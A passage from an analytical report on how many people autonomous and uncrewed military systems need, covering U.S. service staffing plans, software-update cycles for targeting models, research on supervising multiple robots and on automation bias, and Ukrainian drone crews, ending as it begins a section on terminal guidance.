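Much of what else these records and surveys describe is specific to remote piloting. An autonomous drone does not need a launch crew to avoid satellite delay, or a pilot at the controls all night. Its operator may never see the person it is about to kill. Someone may still have to study the recording afterwards, and would see the same injuries without having chosen the target. That might be easier to bear, or might leave the reviewer feeling complicit in something she could not prevent. The surveys of Reaper crews provide little evidence on this question, because a person had decided on every strike.

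The Reaper's crew also keeps track of changes in the commander's purpose, a job that no staffing table lists. The crew stays in touch with commanders, analysts and lawyers throughout the flight, so if a river crossing finished early, for example, someone could tell the pilot over the headset. An army that removes the pilot has to give this job to someone else.

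## Personnel plans for newer uncrewed forces

Since 2024, the U.S. military services have published job descriptions, unit plans and training targets for forces whose aircraft and boats largely steer themselves. Under these plans, fewer people would only fly, and more would also repair the machines and maintain their software. Most of the documents cover uncrewed systems in general, including some that fire only on a person's command.

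### Uncrewed jets at Creech and Beale

The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are semi-autonomous jets that fly with fighters and take tasks from the fighters' pilots. General Atomics and Anduril have built competing prototypes. The most detailed staffing plan is in the Department of the Air Force's *Draft Environmental Assessment Collaborative Combat Aircraft Experimental Operations Unit* (2026), because the service had to estimate how many people would arrive at Creech, its Reaper base in Nevada, before basing the jets there.

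| | Experimental Operations Unit | Test and Training Unit One |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Up to 12 | Up to 40 |
| Officers | 7 | 47 |
| Enlisted | 12 | 332 |
| Civilian employees | 5 | 20 |
| Contractors | 131 | 0 |
| All staff | 155 | 399 |
| Staff per aircraft | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Sorties a year | 520 | 1,300 |

The experimental unit works out tactics and requirements. The training unit would test aircraft, train operators and supply jets for deployment. The plan does not specify how many of its 332 enlisted people would be maintainers, but most of them probably would be, since the proposed buildings include a six-bay hangar, a missile shop and a workshop for maintaining ground equipment.

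The Air Force prefers Beale Air Force Base in California for an Aircraft Readiness Unit, which would keep jets ready to deploy anywhere. A spokesperson said the unit would need "an order of magnitude" fewer people than a traditional fighter or remotely piloted aircraft unit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won't Be 'Schoolhouse' to Teach Pilots*. The spokesperson said this before either prototype had flown, and the service did not say how many jets or people the unit would have.

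CSIS's count for a Reaper patrol works out to 27 people per aircraft, so a tenfold reduction would leave fewer than three. The Creech training unit would have ten per aircraft. Both plans could be right because the units have different jobs. Beale's jets would fly "minimally", according to the U.S. Air Force, while Creech's would each fly about 32 times a year.

Even 32 sorties is not many. Assuming each lasted two hours, a jet would fly about 65 hours a year, compared with almost 1,500 for a Reaper at its peak. The training unit would then need about 150 people per 1,000 flying hours, and the Reaper about 18. Flying hours are an unfair measure of the jets' value, as they are for crewed fighters, but the saving does come from flying the jets less. Flight software doesn't need to practise as a human pilot does, so the Air Force can leave the jets parked and employ fewer people to service them.

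A war would strain this arrangement. Forty jets flying once a day would fly sorties at eight times the training unit's planned rate, and each sortie would require fuel, missiles and inspection. The people who load the missiles also need practice, even if the software does not. The spokesperson said that designers had simplified maintenance, which would help, though nobody has yet shown how much.

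The readiness unit's figures do not include the operators because they are fighter pilots in other squadrons, who work from their own cockpits. Air Force and industry leaders told the magazine that experiments showed a fighter pilot could manage up to six of the uncrewed jets with relative ease. If so, the operator's job moves to someone who already has an aircraft to fly, and the move will appear in a staffing table as a reduction in personnel. Those pilots will also need training, which the Beale unit will not provide.

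Airmen have started to learn the ground work. In April 2026 the experimental unit flew Anduril's jet from a simulated forward base at Edwards in California. Unit members checked the jet before and after flight, loaded and unloaded weapons, and gave the jet its tasks as it taxied and flew, while Anduril technicians helped them maintain it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The exercise was meant to refine procedures for deploying and sustaining the jets, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. In July the unit flew the General Atomics jet from Creech, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) quotes the service as saying the sorties demonstrated reliability. The accounts of both exercises rely on the Air Force and the manufacturers, and do not include labour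 hours per flight.

### The Navy's robotics warfare specialists

In February 2024 the U.S. Navy created an enlisted occupation, or rating, for people who operate and repair uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land, on the water and under it. Its order, *Establishment of the Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating* (2024), calls for experts in fields including computer vision and mission autonomy.

The U.S. Navy's *Robotics Warfare Specialist (RW)* (2024) lists the specialists' duties by pay grade. A petty officer third class, a junior sailor, pilots or monitors the vehicle, repairs its circuits, engine and radios, loads its software and downloads its recordings. A petty officer second class develops and checks mission plans, supervises launches and tracks which software each vehicle carries. A petty officer first class validates the recorded data and plans communications, and a chief petty officer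 approves mission plans. The Navy keeps all these tasks within one small career field, whereas the river brigade divided them among an operator, a planner, a maintainer and a data specialist.

The list assigns work to grades but does not set a number of people per vessel. The Navy does not appear to have published crew ratios for Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 3 in San Diego, which Seawaves identifies as the owner of a small robotic reconnaissance boat. The list's engine-repair tasks give small surface vehicles as examples but not medium or large ones, so sailors in other ratings or contractors probably repair the larger ships' engines. If a fuel filter blocks in mid-ocean on a ship with nobody aboard, the ship must have built-in spares or a crew must go out and board it.

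The U.S. Navy (2026) added basic programming to the knowledge it expects of these sailors. This is a modest version of the hacker-corporal that Goldfarb and Lindsay imagined, since rewriting targeting software at sea would take much more skill.

### The Army's four-soldier drone team

On a panel at the Army's main trade gathering in October 2025, Brigadier General Travis McIntosh, deputy commander of the 101st Airborne Division, said that a drone ambush took four soldiers: one to fly, one to stand guard, one to carry the equipment and one to set up antennas. He called this "the wrong math", an often-repeated complaint, according to Defense One's first-hand report, *The Army wants drones that understand 'commander's intent'* (2025). He said autonomy would help once soldiers could fly drones "by command, not by pilot" and the drones could understand commander's intent.

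His worry makes sense across a whole brigade. An average brigade in his division has 300 to 400 drones and can have up to 5,000 soldiers, he said in Army Times' *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says*. If 350 drones each needed a dedicated team of four, they would occupy 1,400 soldiers, more than a quarter of a full brigade. The drones would never all fly at once, but the soldiers carrying them could not also carry mortars. The complaint also predates the panel. A trade blog, The Droning Company's *Army* (2023), quoted another Army general, Michael McCurry, on the paradox that the service's "unmanned" formations were larger than its manned ones.

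Software would replace only some of the four soldiers on a drone team. It could do the pilot's job, and it might also remove the need for a guard, who is there partly because a soldier looking at a screen cannot watch the surroundings. Someone would still have to carry the equipment, though a lighter drone would make that easier. A drone that finds its own target does not need a constant link, so the team could go without the soldier who handles the antennas, but it would then be unable to recall the drone.

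The trade site DroneXL (2025) reports that flying a current commercial drone takes two soldiers. McIntosh was counting everyone on an ambush, so the figures need not conflict. Neither figure was measured in a trial, and McIntosh was arguing for software that his division wanted. The larger saving would come if the same four soldiers launched four drones instead of one. That would cut the labour per drone by three-quarters but send just as many people forward.

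Major General Clair Gill, the Army's senior aviator, said that soldiers would programme the drone, perhaps through a large language model, and that algorithms would carry out the instructions "in a very disciplined fashion". The panel did not describe a machine that understands intent. A drone that follows spoken instructions is easier to use than one with a joystick, but the soldier still has to anticipate situations the instructions don't cover.

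### Drone soldiers, robotics technicians and AI officers

The Army has merged its drone operators and drone repairers into one occupation, 15X. Nieberg (2026) reported in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* that more than 250 soldiers had finished the 15-week course by late August 2026. The Army expected to train 770 by the end of the year and planned for 2,000 to 3,000 in all. The soldiers learn to assemble, fix and fly drones of many sizes. Colonel Michael Gourgues, whose brigade runs the training, compared the job to mastering thirty different weapons at once and said instructors were changing the course for every class.

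Merging the operator and repairer jobs means a unit no longer has one soldier sitting idle while it waits for the other. Repairs still take as long, and a soldier who flew all night may have to fix the drone in the morning. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) warned of burnout as the Army combines specialties in its air-defence force, and suggested that the Army treat the drone merger as a case study.

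Two smaller groups deal with planning and software. The first, robotics technicians, are warrant officers (technical specialists who rank between sergeants and commissioned officers). According to Soldier Systems, they serve at brigade level and above, where they plan robotic operations, fit them into the wider plan, and design and build equipment for tactical problems. The U.S. Army's *Forging Overmatch*, which covers the first graduates, also lists defence against enemy robots among their duties. They are best placed to advise a river commander on which tasks she cannot assign to her drones.

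The U.S. Army's AI officers (code 49B) will build, deploy and maintain AI systems after graduate-level training, according to the Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). Officers could apply from January 2026 and were to move into the new jobs by October. The Army did not say how many it wanted, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025), so outsiders cannot tell whether each brigade will get one or a few will work together at a distant headquarters.

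In 2024 Ukraine set up a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, alongside its army, navy and air force, whereas American 15X soldiers belong to the aviation branch but serve with infantry and armour. A separate branch can build careers around drones, but soldiers attached to the infantry are closer to the commander whose intent they have to translate. The choice of branch does not by itself determine how many people each drone needs.

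### Spare parts and extra duties

Many of the Army's drone operators are assigned to other jobs. In *Drone Dominance in Contact* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the 2nd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division described the drone operator role as an "additional duty" for infantry soldiers. Pentagon policy calls for at least one operator per squad, or more than 150 in the brigade, and three instructors had to train them all. Each operator must practise every month, but a staffing table would show no new posts for them.

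The brigade proposed to divide drone maintenance into levels. Squad operators would change batteries, propellers and antennas, install software updates and record flights. A "drone sergeant" in each company would solder, replace motor controllers and test-fly repaired drones. A trainer in each battalion would check the work and arrange harder repairs, and brigade staff would manage money and parts. The brigade thought this would remove the need for a dedicated maintenance technician in the battalion's support company.

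The brigade's shortage of spare parts was worse than its shortage of people. It grounded nearly 85% of one type of reconnaissance drone in the brigade's reconnaissance company, and better autonomy would not have got those drones flying. In the 90 days before a major exercise, the company could pay to repair only three of its six systems of that type, which used up all the money on its purchase cards. Requests for larger sums went to review boards and could take months. This is the brigade's own account, from an article asking for a parts budget, but in it the brigade admits to a specific and unflattering failure.

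### Software and data as maintenance

A drone's recognition software becomes less accurate over time even when nothing in it breaks, because conditions change from those it was trained on. Suppose the enemy starts covering lorries on the river road with timber frames, and the drones stop recognising them. Fixing this takes six steps.

1. **Collect.** Someone gathers recordings of the disguised lorries. The Navy gives the downloading and processing to junior petty officers and the validation to a petty officer first class. A drone that destroys itself on its target brings no recording home, so other sensors have to supply the pictures.
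2. **Retrain.** Analysts mark the lorries in the recordings, and engineers use them to retrain the software. The Army's AI officers might do this, or the manufacturer might. The Navy's then chief, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, wanted sailors to give input to "machine-learning feedback processes", the U.S. Navy reported, which suggests that she expected them to supply and criticise the data while others rebuilt the model.
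3. **Test.** Testers run the new version on the disguised lorries and on everything the old version handled. With invented figures, the update might raise recognition of disguised lorries from 40% to 85%, but also raise the share of ambulances mistaken for lorries from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. A test limited to lorries would miss this.
4. **Approve.** Somebody with authority decides whether the gain is worth the new errors. Under the Pentagon's directive, a change that takes an autonomous weapon outside its original approval must go back to senior officials.
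5. **Distribute.** Sailors or squad operators load the approved version, and somebody confirms that every drone has it. At ten minutes each, 350 drones would take one technician 58 hours. With 150 operators working at once it would take less than half an hour, but a few would probably forget.
6. **Keep a way back.** The unit stores the earlier version, with the maps and target profiles that work with it, and practises restoring it. Going back undoes the new errors and makes the drones blind to disguised lorries again.

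The Navy's duties cover much of the first and fifth steps in detail, and one sailor's job includes keeping "configuration control" of software and patches. Retraining, testing and approval involve people further from the fighting, and the published job descriptions are much vaguer about who they are.

The services do not appear to have published how long the whole cycle takes. Gourgues said his instructors could obtain and demonstrate a new type of drone within a week or two, but that estimate covers teaching rather than weapons testing. In a hypothetical cycle, a unit might need two days to collect and label data, one to retrain the software, six to test it, three to approve it and two to distribute it. The update would arrive after fourteen days, so an enemy who changed disguises every ten days would always be ahead. A computer twice as fast would save only half a day. Cutting testing from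 six days to two would save four days, but the unit might then distribute an update that causes the weapon to attack ambulances.

### The contractor share

Contractors would make up 85% of the staff in the experimental unit at Creech and none in the training unit, or 24% of the two units combined. The Air Force probably wants the manufacturers' technicians nearby while the design is changing, and its own airmen to take over afterwards. Airmen would be easier to deploy because they have to go where they are sent, while contractors' duties depend on their contracts and their legal position near the fighting is less clear.

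A zero in the contractor column means only that no contractors would work at the base. An estimate of traffic at Creech would not count engineers who retrain the software each month from a company's office, even if the unit depended on them.

Army units depend on companies too. The U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting* describes combat engineers at Fort Hood who tried remote and autonomous machines and found that they needed more training and support from industry. The 10th Mountain brigade considered support contracts but preferred its own stock of parts, because a vendor that failed to deliver could ground its drones. Software is harder to stockpile than parts such as propellers, because retraining a target model takes data, computers and people who know the code, and often only the manufacturer has all of these.

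### Claimed savings and independent checks

The Army planned to cut nearly 6,500 of about 30,000 active-duty aviation jobs in fiscal years 2026 and 2027 as it turned to drones, Task & Purpose reported. These cuts look like the clearest saving, and set against 2,000 to 3,000 drone soldiers, they suggest a net reduction of at least 3,500. But the jobs being cut belong largely to helicopter pilots, crews and mechanics, and a small drone cannot carry troops or the wounded as a helicopter does. Some of the drone soldiers already held drone jobs. The estimate also leaves out infantry soldiers who operate drones as an extra duty, who would number 4,500 if thirty brigades had 150 each.

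No independent audit of the Air Force's tenfold claim seems to be public, but audits of other programmes give some reason for caution. In 2026 the GAO found that the services had generally missed their availability goals, including those for operators and maintainers. An earlier GAO report covered the KC-46, a new crewed refuelling tanker, whose programme office admitted that the Air Force had not planned for enough skilled people to service it. Some bases that flew both the old and new tankers had all the maintainers they were entitled to, but about 75% of those maintainers lacked the necessary experience, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A unit can therefore meet its staffing plan and still struggle to get aircraft into the air. The Reaper force had similar trouble with instructors.

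All the plans are forecasts, and most come from people who want money or equipment. The White House asked for nearly $1 billion to start buying the uncrewed jets in fiscal 2027, while the House voted to cut their research funds by nearly $137 million, MeriTalk reported. The Air Force has a reason to promise small units while it defends that request. The 10th Mountain brigade wanted parts and training time, so it had a reason to emphasize its shortages. The Creech assessment is less subject to this pressure because it was meant to estimate the burden on roads and schools, but it gives upper limits for aircraft and was still a draft when the Air Force published it. Gourgues expected the Army to reduce the number of recruits once it understood how it wanted to fight with drones, and said that even the target of 2,000 to 3,000 soldiers could change within a year.

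## Experiments on supervising automated systems

Air Force leaders have said a fighter pilot could manage up to six uncrewed jets. Researchers have tested such claims for more than twenty years, first in simulators and later with real robots on military training grounds. They have also tested whether people who supervise a machine notice when it is wrong.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

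Olsen and Goodrich (2003) proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of similar vehicles that one person can operate at once:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to set it going again. If each drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle ten drones, because she can attend to the other nine before the first needs her again.

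The formula assumes that each drone needs help at the moment she becomes free. In practice, drones have to wait, and Mary Cummings and her colleagues added the waiting time, WT, to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of two minutes, the same operator can manage only 9/3 + 1 = 4 drones.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identified three reasons that a vehicle waits for its operator: she is reorienting herself after turning to it, she is busy with something else, or she does not realise that it needs her attention. In their simulation, including these waits cut the predicted number of vehicles one operator could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. The number still fell by 36% when automation left the operator only exceptions to handle.

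Unnoticed problems matter most for a weapon because it may never alert the operator. The river drones can fly unattended until six, but by the commander's standard their neglect time ends at ten past five, with the early crossing. An engineer who measured only flying and target recognition would overestimate how many drones the operator could supervise.

A low average workload can also hide long waits for help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed how much human help one robot needed while it learned physical tasks, then estimated that ten such robots would occupy between 8.5% and 30.8% of one person's time, depending on the task. In the most demanding task, which involved a test tube, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help, so one person could in principle serve about 32 robots. But if ten robots all needed their 42 seconds at the same moment, the last would wait more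 than six minutes. An enemy jammer could cause such a backlog by disrupting every drone at once.

Letting robots decide whether a problem warrants an interruption could keep the operator from receiving too many requests. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) models a team in which each robot compares the disadvantage of waiting for the operator with the risk of continuing alone. In a weapon, however, the software would then determine which uncertain judgments a person reviews, and it would not request a review if it was highly confident in a wrong identification, such as mistaking a milk tanker for an army lorry.

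The number of robots one person can supervise varies widely across experiments. In an early simulated search task, described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. A later study found that one person could command eight to twelve. *Plan or not* (2014) reports much lower figures for a search-and-rescue task in which participants also solved puzzles. Fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once, was 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not, so one robot took up about 43% of a participant's attention with planning and 60% without it.

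Six jets per pilot is within this range, but the figure means little without a description of the task. If flying her own aircraft takes half the pilot's attention, she can supervise five vehicles instead of the ten in the first example, and fewer once waiting time is counted.

### One operator and more than a hundred robots

Operators can exceed these limits by giving one order to a whole group of robots and having software divide up the task. Adding robots then adds little work for the operator, whereas the work of instructing each robot separately grows at least in proportion to the number of robots.

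The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested this approach in its OFFSET programme. The final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town of about 45 buildings at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. Printed tags represented enemies, civilians, bombs and other objects, and Bluetooth signals simulated attacks. Two industrial teams each used a swarm of small drones and ground robots.

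In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) reported on the team led by Raytheon BBN and answered "Yes!" The operator wore a virtual reality headset that displayed the robots in a three-dimensional model of the town. The operator loaded a prepared plan, started each phase and issued new orders, such as to survey a building. Software could then choose suitable nearby robots and plan their routes.

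Sensors recorded signs of strain, including heart-rate variability and posture, along with speech and background noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these into a workload estimate and classed any score of 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% reached that level, which amounts to about half an hour out of seventeen hours. Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology (*One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*) that operators crossed the threshold often, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed their missions.

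This is useful evidence that the arrangement can work, but it is weak evidence about ordinary soldiers, because the study's two operators had both helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The workload algorithm had also been trained on a different task, a simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft. It used a modeled figure for visual workload instead of a measured one, although the operators spent their shifts looking into a headset. The true overload could therefore have been higher or lower than 3.2%.

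The second team, from Northrop Grumman, set the larger record, with one operator controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*). The operator used a laptop and mouse to sketch search areas and routes on a map. In one mission, it took nine orders to send out every available vehicle.

Many more people kept the swarm going:

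| Role | People | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | 1 | Set objectives, made the plan and changed it as events unfolded |
| Swarm operator | 1 | Turned the plan into orders for the swarm |
| Health engineer | 1 | Watched the network and diagnosed faults in individual robots |
| Field operations officer | 1 | Managed launch, recovery, repair and safety |
| Field support | 8–9 | Placed, recovered and prepared the vehicles |
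| Network engineer | 1 | Helped with the radio network, on behalf of its manufacturer |

The swarm therefore had 174 vehicles per operator but only 12 or 13 per person. Taranta and colleagues settled on the main roles over several exercises by finding how much responsibility one person could take without being overloaded. They expect better hardware to reduce the need for field support, and some of the safety work was needed only because this was an experiment. But the count leaves out the engineers who wrote the software. The Raytheon team also needed people on the ground to change batteries and walk among the landed drones with a device that "revived" those the mock enemy had disabled.

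In the Northrop Grumman experiment, the operator did not have to decide what the swarm was for, because a separate commander followed the mission and revised the plan without giving the robots orders. A force that copied the ratio of 174 to 1 but left out that commander would be using a riskier arrangement that the experiment did not test.

The missions also required less judgment than an attack would. The Northrop Grumman swarm mostly did reconnaissance, because its ground robots could not position themselves accurately enough to enter buildings. The tags encoded what each object was, so once a robot had read one, nobody had to decide whether an unclear figure was a combatant or a civilian. The team did not measure the operator's workload, and said a full user study should follow once better tactics were available.

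Requiring an operator to approve each attack would largely cancel the advantage of group commands. Suppose each of a hundred drones finds a possible target every twenty minutes, and the operator needs half a minute to judge each one. She would face fifty minutes of decisions every twenty minutes. The OFFSET results support having one person direct a hundred robots as they search a town, but they do not support having that person approve each of the robots' attacks.

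Working with more robots can be tiring even without such decisions. In *From One to Many* (2024), people who interacted with a larger number of active robots found the task harder, particularly in longer sessions, and became more emotionally aroused. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier studies had also found that workload rose with the number of ground robots and often reduced performance. She pointed out that aerial vehicles meet fewer obstacles, which may help explain why the newer swarms did better.

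### Accepting a machine's mistakes

An operator with time to check each decision may still accept a bad one. Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Eighty students performed a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, even though accurate instruments in front of them showed the instructions were wrong.

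*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested people's trust in a robot's advice during a simulated drone mission. Participants decided whether people in images were enemies or civilians and whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its opinion contained no information about the target. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, which made their performance substantially worse.

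*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a human or an AI, and could then change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and how the researchers described the aid also affected participants' choices.

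This pattern suggests that a short introductory course could worsen some operators' decisions by replacing caution with misplaced confidence. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge of AI and did not assign it at random, so people who knew more may also have differed in education or interest in technology. To find out what a course does, an army would have to give it to only some operators and compare their decisions with those of the rest.

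Other experiments changed people's behaviour directly. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people checked an aid more thoroughly if they had seen it fail during training, although this did not eliminate the problem. A military training school could use both remedies at little cost. An instructor could load a faulty target profile into the drones' simulator without warning and later ask the operators to explain every attack they allowed.

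The participants in these studies were students and members of the public, without rank, orders or long experience with the equipment. Soldiers might check more carefully because they know what a mistake can do, or less carefully because their organisation has bought the machine, approved it and told them to use it.

### How much of the decision belongs to the human

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure how far the person who approves an attack really influences the outcome. Their measure is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's information is known:

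Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, such as attack or no attack, and Y is the information from the automation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. The vertical bar means "given", so H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when Y is known.

Suppose the software marks half the vehicles on the road as targets, and the operator always does what it recommends. Before seeing the recommendation, an observer would give an attack on a given vehicle a probability of one half, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Once she sees the recommendation, she knows what will happen, so the remaining uncertainty is zero and the operator's share is 0/1 = 0.

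If the operator instead overrules one in ten recommendations to attack and one in ten to hold fire, the observer is still slightly unsure of the operator's decision after seeing the recommendation. The remaining entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47%. The share is 100% for an operator who decides independently of the software.

The measure describes an operator's causal influence, not decision quality or blame. An operator who decides by tossing a coin scores 100%, while one who examines every vehicle and correctly agrees with a flawless machine scores zero, the same as one who approves everything without looking. The measure also hides the commander's influence, because the match score she approved before launch is part of the automation. A human may therefore have shaped the outcome even when the operator scores zero.

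Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon whose operator sees separate evidence about each target and combines it sensibly with the machine's verdict. They measured the skill of the operator and the machine by sensitivity, which is the number of standard deviations between average readings for targets and for other objects. The operator's share falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times. As machines improve, a rule that requires a human in the loop could therefore preserve the human's formal role but leave the human almost no influence.

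Operators can regain some of that influence when their values differ from those of the machine's designers. Suppose the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, but she considers mistaken attacks far more serious than its designers did. She should then rely on it less, and in the model her share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. People can therefore contribute something useful when a commander's priorities differ from the manufacturer's, even if the software is more sensitive than they are.

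The model gives the same score whether the operator must approve an attack or can only stop it, because she makes the final decision in both cases. This result holds only if time is ignored. In a real attack, an operator who is distracted for ten seconds prevents the strike if her approval is required, but allows it if she can only veto. The model also leaves out stress, stamina and training, and assumes that the operator knows how good the machine is.

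*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) then compared the model with real behaviour. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors, judging by length whether each rectangle came from an intact group, which was generally shorter, or a defective group, which was generally longer. The groups' lengths overlapped, and some participants had a harder task because their groups overlapped more. An aid gave its classification with a red or green light. Every participant worked with both a good aid, right 87% of the time, and a poor one, right 69% of the time. They gained or lost points after each decision.

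| Participant's own ability | Aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Good | 12% | 46% |
| High | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| High | Good | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the pattern well, with one large exception. Low-ability participants with a good aid overruled it far too often, apparently because they overestimated their own skill. They would have scored better by following the light every time. This is the opposite of automation bias, and telling these people to be more sceptical of the machine would have made their results worse. An operator needs to know when the machine is likely to be better than she is, which is difficult to learn in war because she gets no score after each attack.

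Participants also felt less responsible when the aid was good. Those with low ability rated their contribution at 2.5 out of 7 with the good aid and 4.3 with the poor one. In a second experiment with 30 students, the good aid sometimes used a much more cautious threshold than the participants should have, flagging 65% of intact items as defective. Across the two experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with both measured and felt responsibility. Operators may therefore feel less answerable for attacks when their army buys better targeting software, even if their formal duties stay the same.

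### Boredom, fatigue, jamming and fear

Experiments usually include more errors than an army would accept from a weapon, because researchers need enough errors to study. If a weapon made one mistake in every thousand decisions, about 90% of participants in a hundred-decision session would never see one. In the Tel Aviv task, 40% of the items were defective. Frequent errors keep participants more alert than a supervisor who has watched the software work properly for a month.

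*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio et al., 2013) tested conditions closer to a quiet watch. Participants spent four hours supervising simulated vehicles that needed input only every ten, twenty or thirty minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time, but four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of it, and one of them did well by regularly switching attention back and forth. A supervisor may not have to watch the screen continuously, provided she looks back before something goes wrong. However, four hours is much shorter than weeks of night shifts, and these vehicles prompted people to act, which a weapon operating under an outdated purpose would not do.

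Douer and Meyer kept each block to fifty decisions so that fatigue would not affect their results. That was sensible for testing a model, but it leaves out the lack of sleep that Reaper crews describe. The loss of skill that worried Bainbridge is even harder to test in an afternoon session, because it takes months or years to develop.

Jamming would change the operator's task. Adams and colleagues assumed that the operator had reliable, fast links to the battlefield, although individual robots sometimes lost contact behind buildings. Under heavy jamming, the display may show where the drones were five minutes ago, and an order to stop may reach only some of them. The operator then has to reason about drones she cannot see, which gets harder as drones are added, even if she gives no more orders.

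Fear could affect people's decisions in either direction. A Patriot crew that rejects a correct warning may die, while a student in an experiment only loses a point, so the crew has a much stronger reason to accept a doubtful alarm. A drone operator several kilometres from the road is in less immediate danger, but may fear for the troops at the river and be reluctant to recall weapons that seem to protect them. Researchers cannot ethically recreate that fear, though they could add sleep loss, broken links and commanders who change their minds. An army could also plant an occasional false target in a week-long exercise without telling the crews when to expect it, much as airports insert images of fake weapons to test baggage screeners.

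## Field reports from Ukraine

Drone crews in Ukraine work under jamming, lost sleep and fear, which experiments mostly leave out. They also work in secrecy, and most people who describe their work in public have something to gain by doing so. Units want donations and recruits, manufacturers want orders, and ministries want allies to keep sending money. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI systems, relies on educated guesswork where the public record has gaps. It also found that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, a data-analysis company, without scrutiny. A dozen newspapers can repeat a remark that a commander made to another paper, so a widely reported event may have only one source.

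### The crew and the people behind it

The most common attack drone is a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, which a pilot wearing video goggles flies into the target. Most crews have two to five people, and in the smallest crews each person does two jobs. The table shows how the work changes with terminal guidance, which is software that steers the last stretch of an attack, and how it changes if the pilot moves away from the front.

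| Role | Work on a mission | With terminal guidance | If the pilot moves to the rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Flies the drone and decides when to attack | Marks the target earlier, then lets software steer | Works from a distant control room |
| Navigator | Follows the map and a reconnaissance drone's video, directs the pilot, talks to headquarters | Has to help identify the target from farther away | Can move with the pilot |
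| Technician or armourer | Assembles the drone, sets its radio, attaches and arms the explosive | Also checks the camera and the software version | Stays near the front |
| Driver | Brings people, drones and batteries, and gets the crew out | Makes fewer trips if fewer drones miss | Stays near the front |

The navigator probably does the most to keep an attack within the commander's intent, because the pilot sees only what is in front of the drone. If friendly troops enter the village, headquarters tells the navigator.

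A workshop some way behind the crew prepares and repairs the drones. Its technicians switch radios to frequencies the enemy has not yet jammed, swap day cameras for thermal ones, solder broken boards and strip wrecks for parts. Tucha (2026) reported in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* that Mykola Zinkevych, who commands NC13, a Ukrainian unit of armed ground robots, considers the workshop important enough to discuss alongside tactics. NC13 carries out only attacks and defensive missions, while a separate unit, NOVA, handles supply and evacuation for the whole brigade.

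Software is developed farther from the front. Officials, arms makers, programmers and investors all test new systems at the front, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). More than 100 companies can use a government store of battlefield footage to train software that recognises enemy drones. A count of the crew leaves out the people who sort and label that footage. Units and companies seldom publish how long a repair or a software update takes, so outsiders cannot work out how many technicians each crew needs.

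### Terminal guidance and the pilot's last decision

Troops put jammers on the vehicles and positions they want to protect, so a drone often loses its radio link just as it gets close. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. A drone that a pilot steers by hand will then usually crash or miss.

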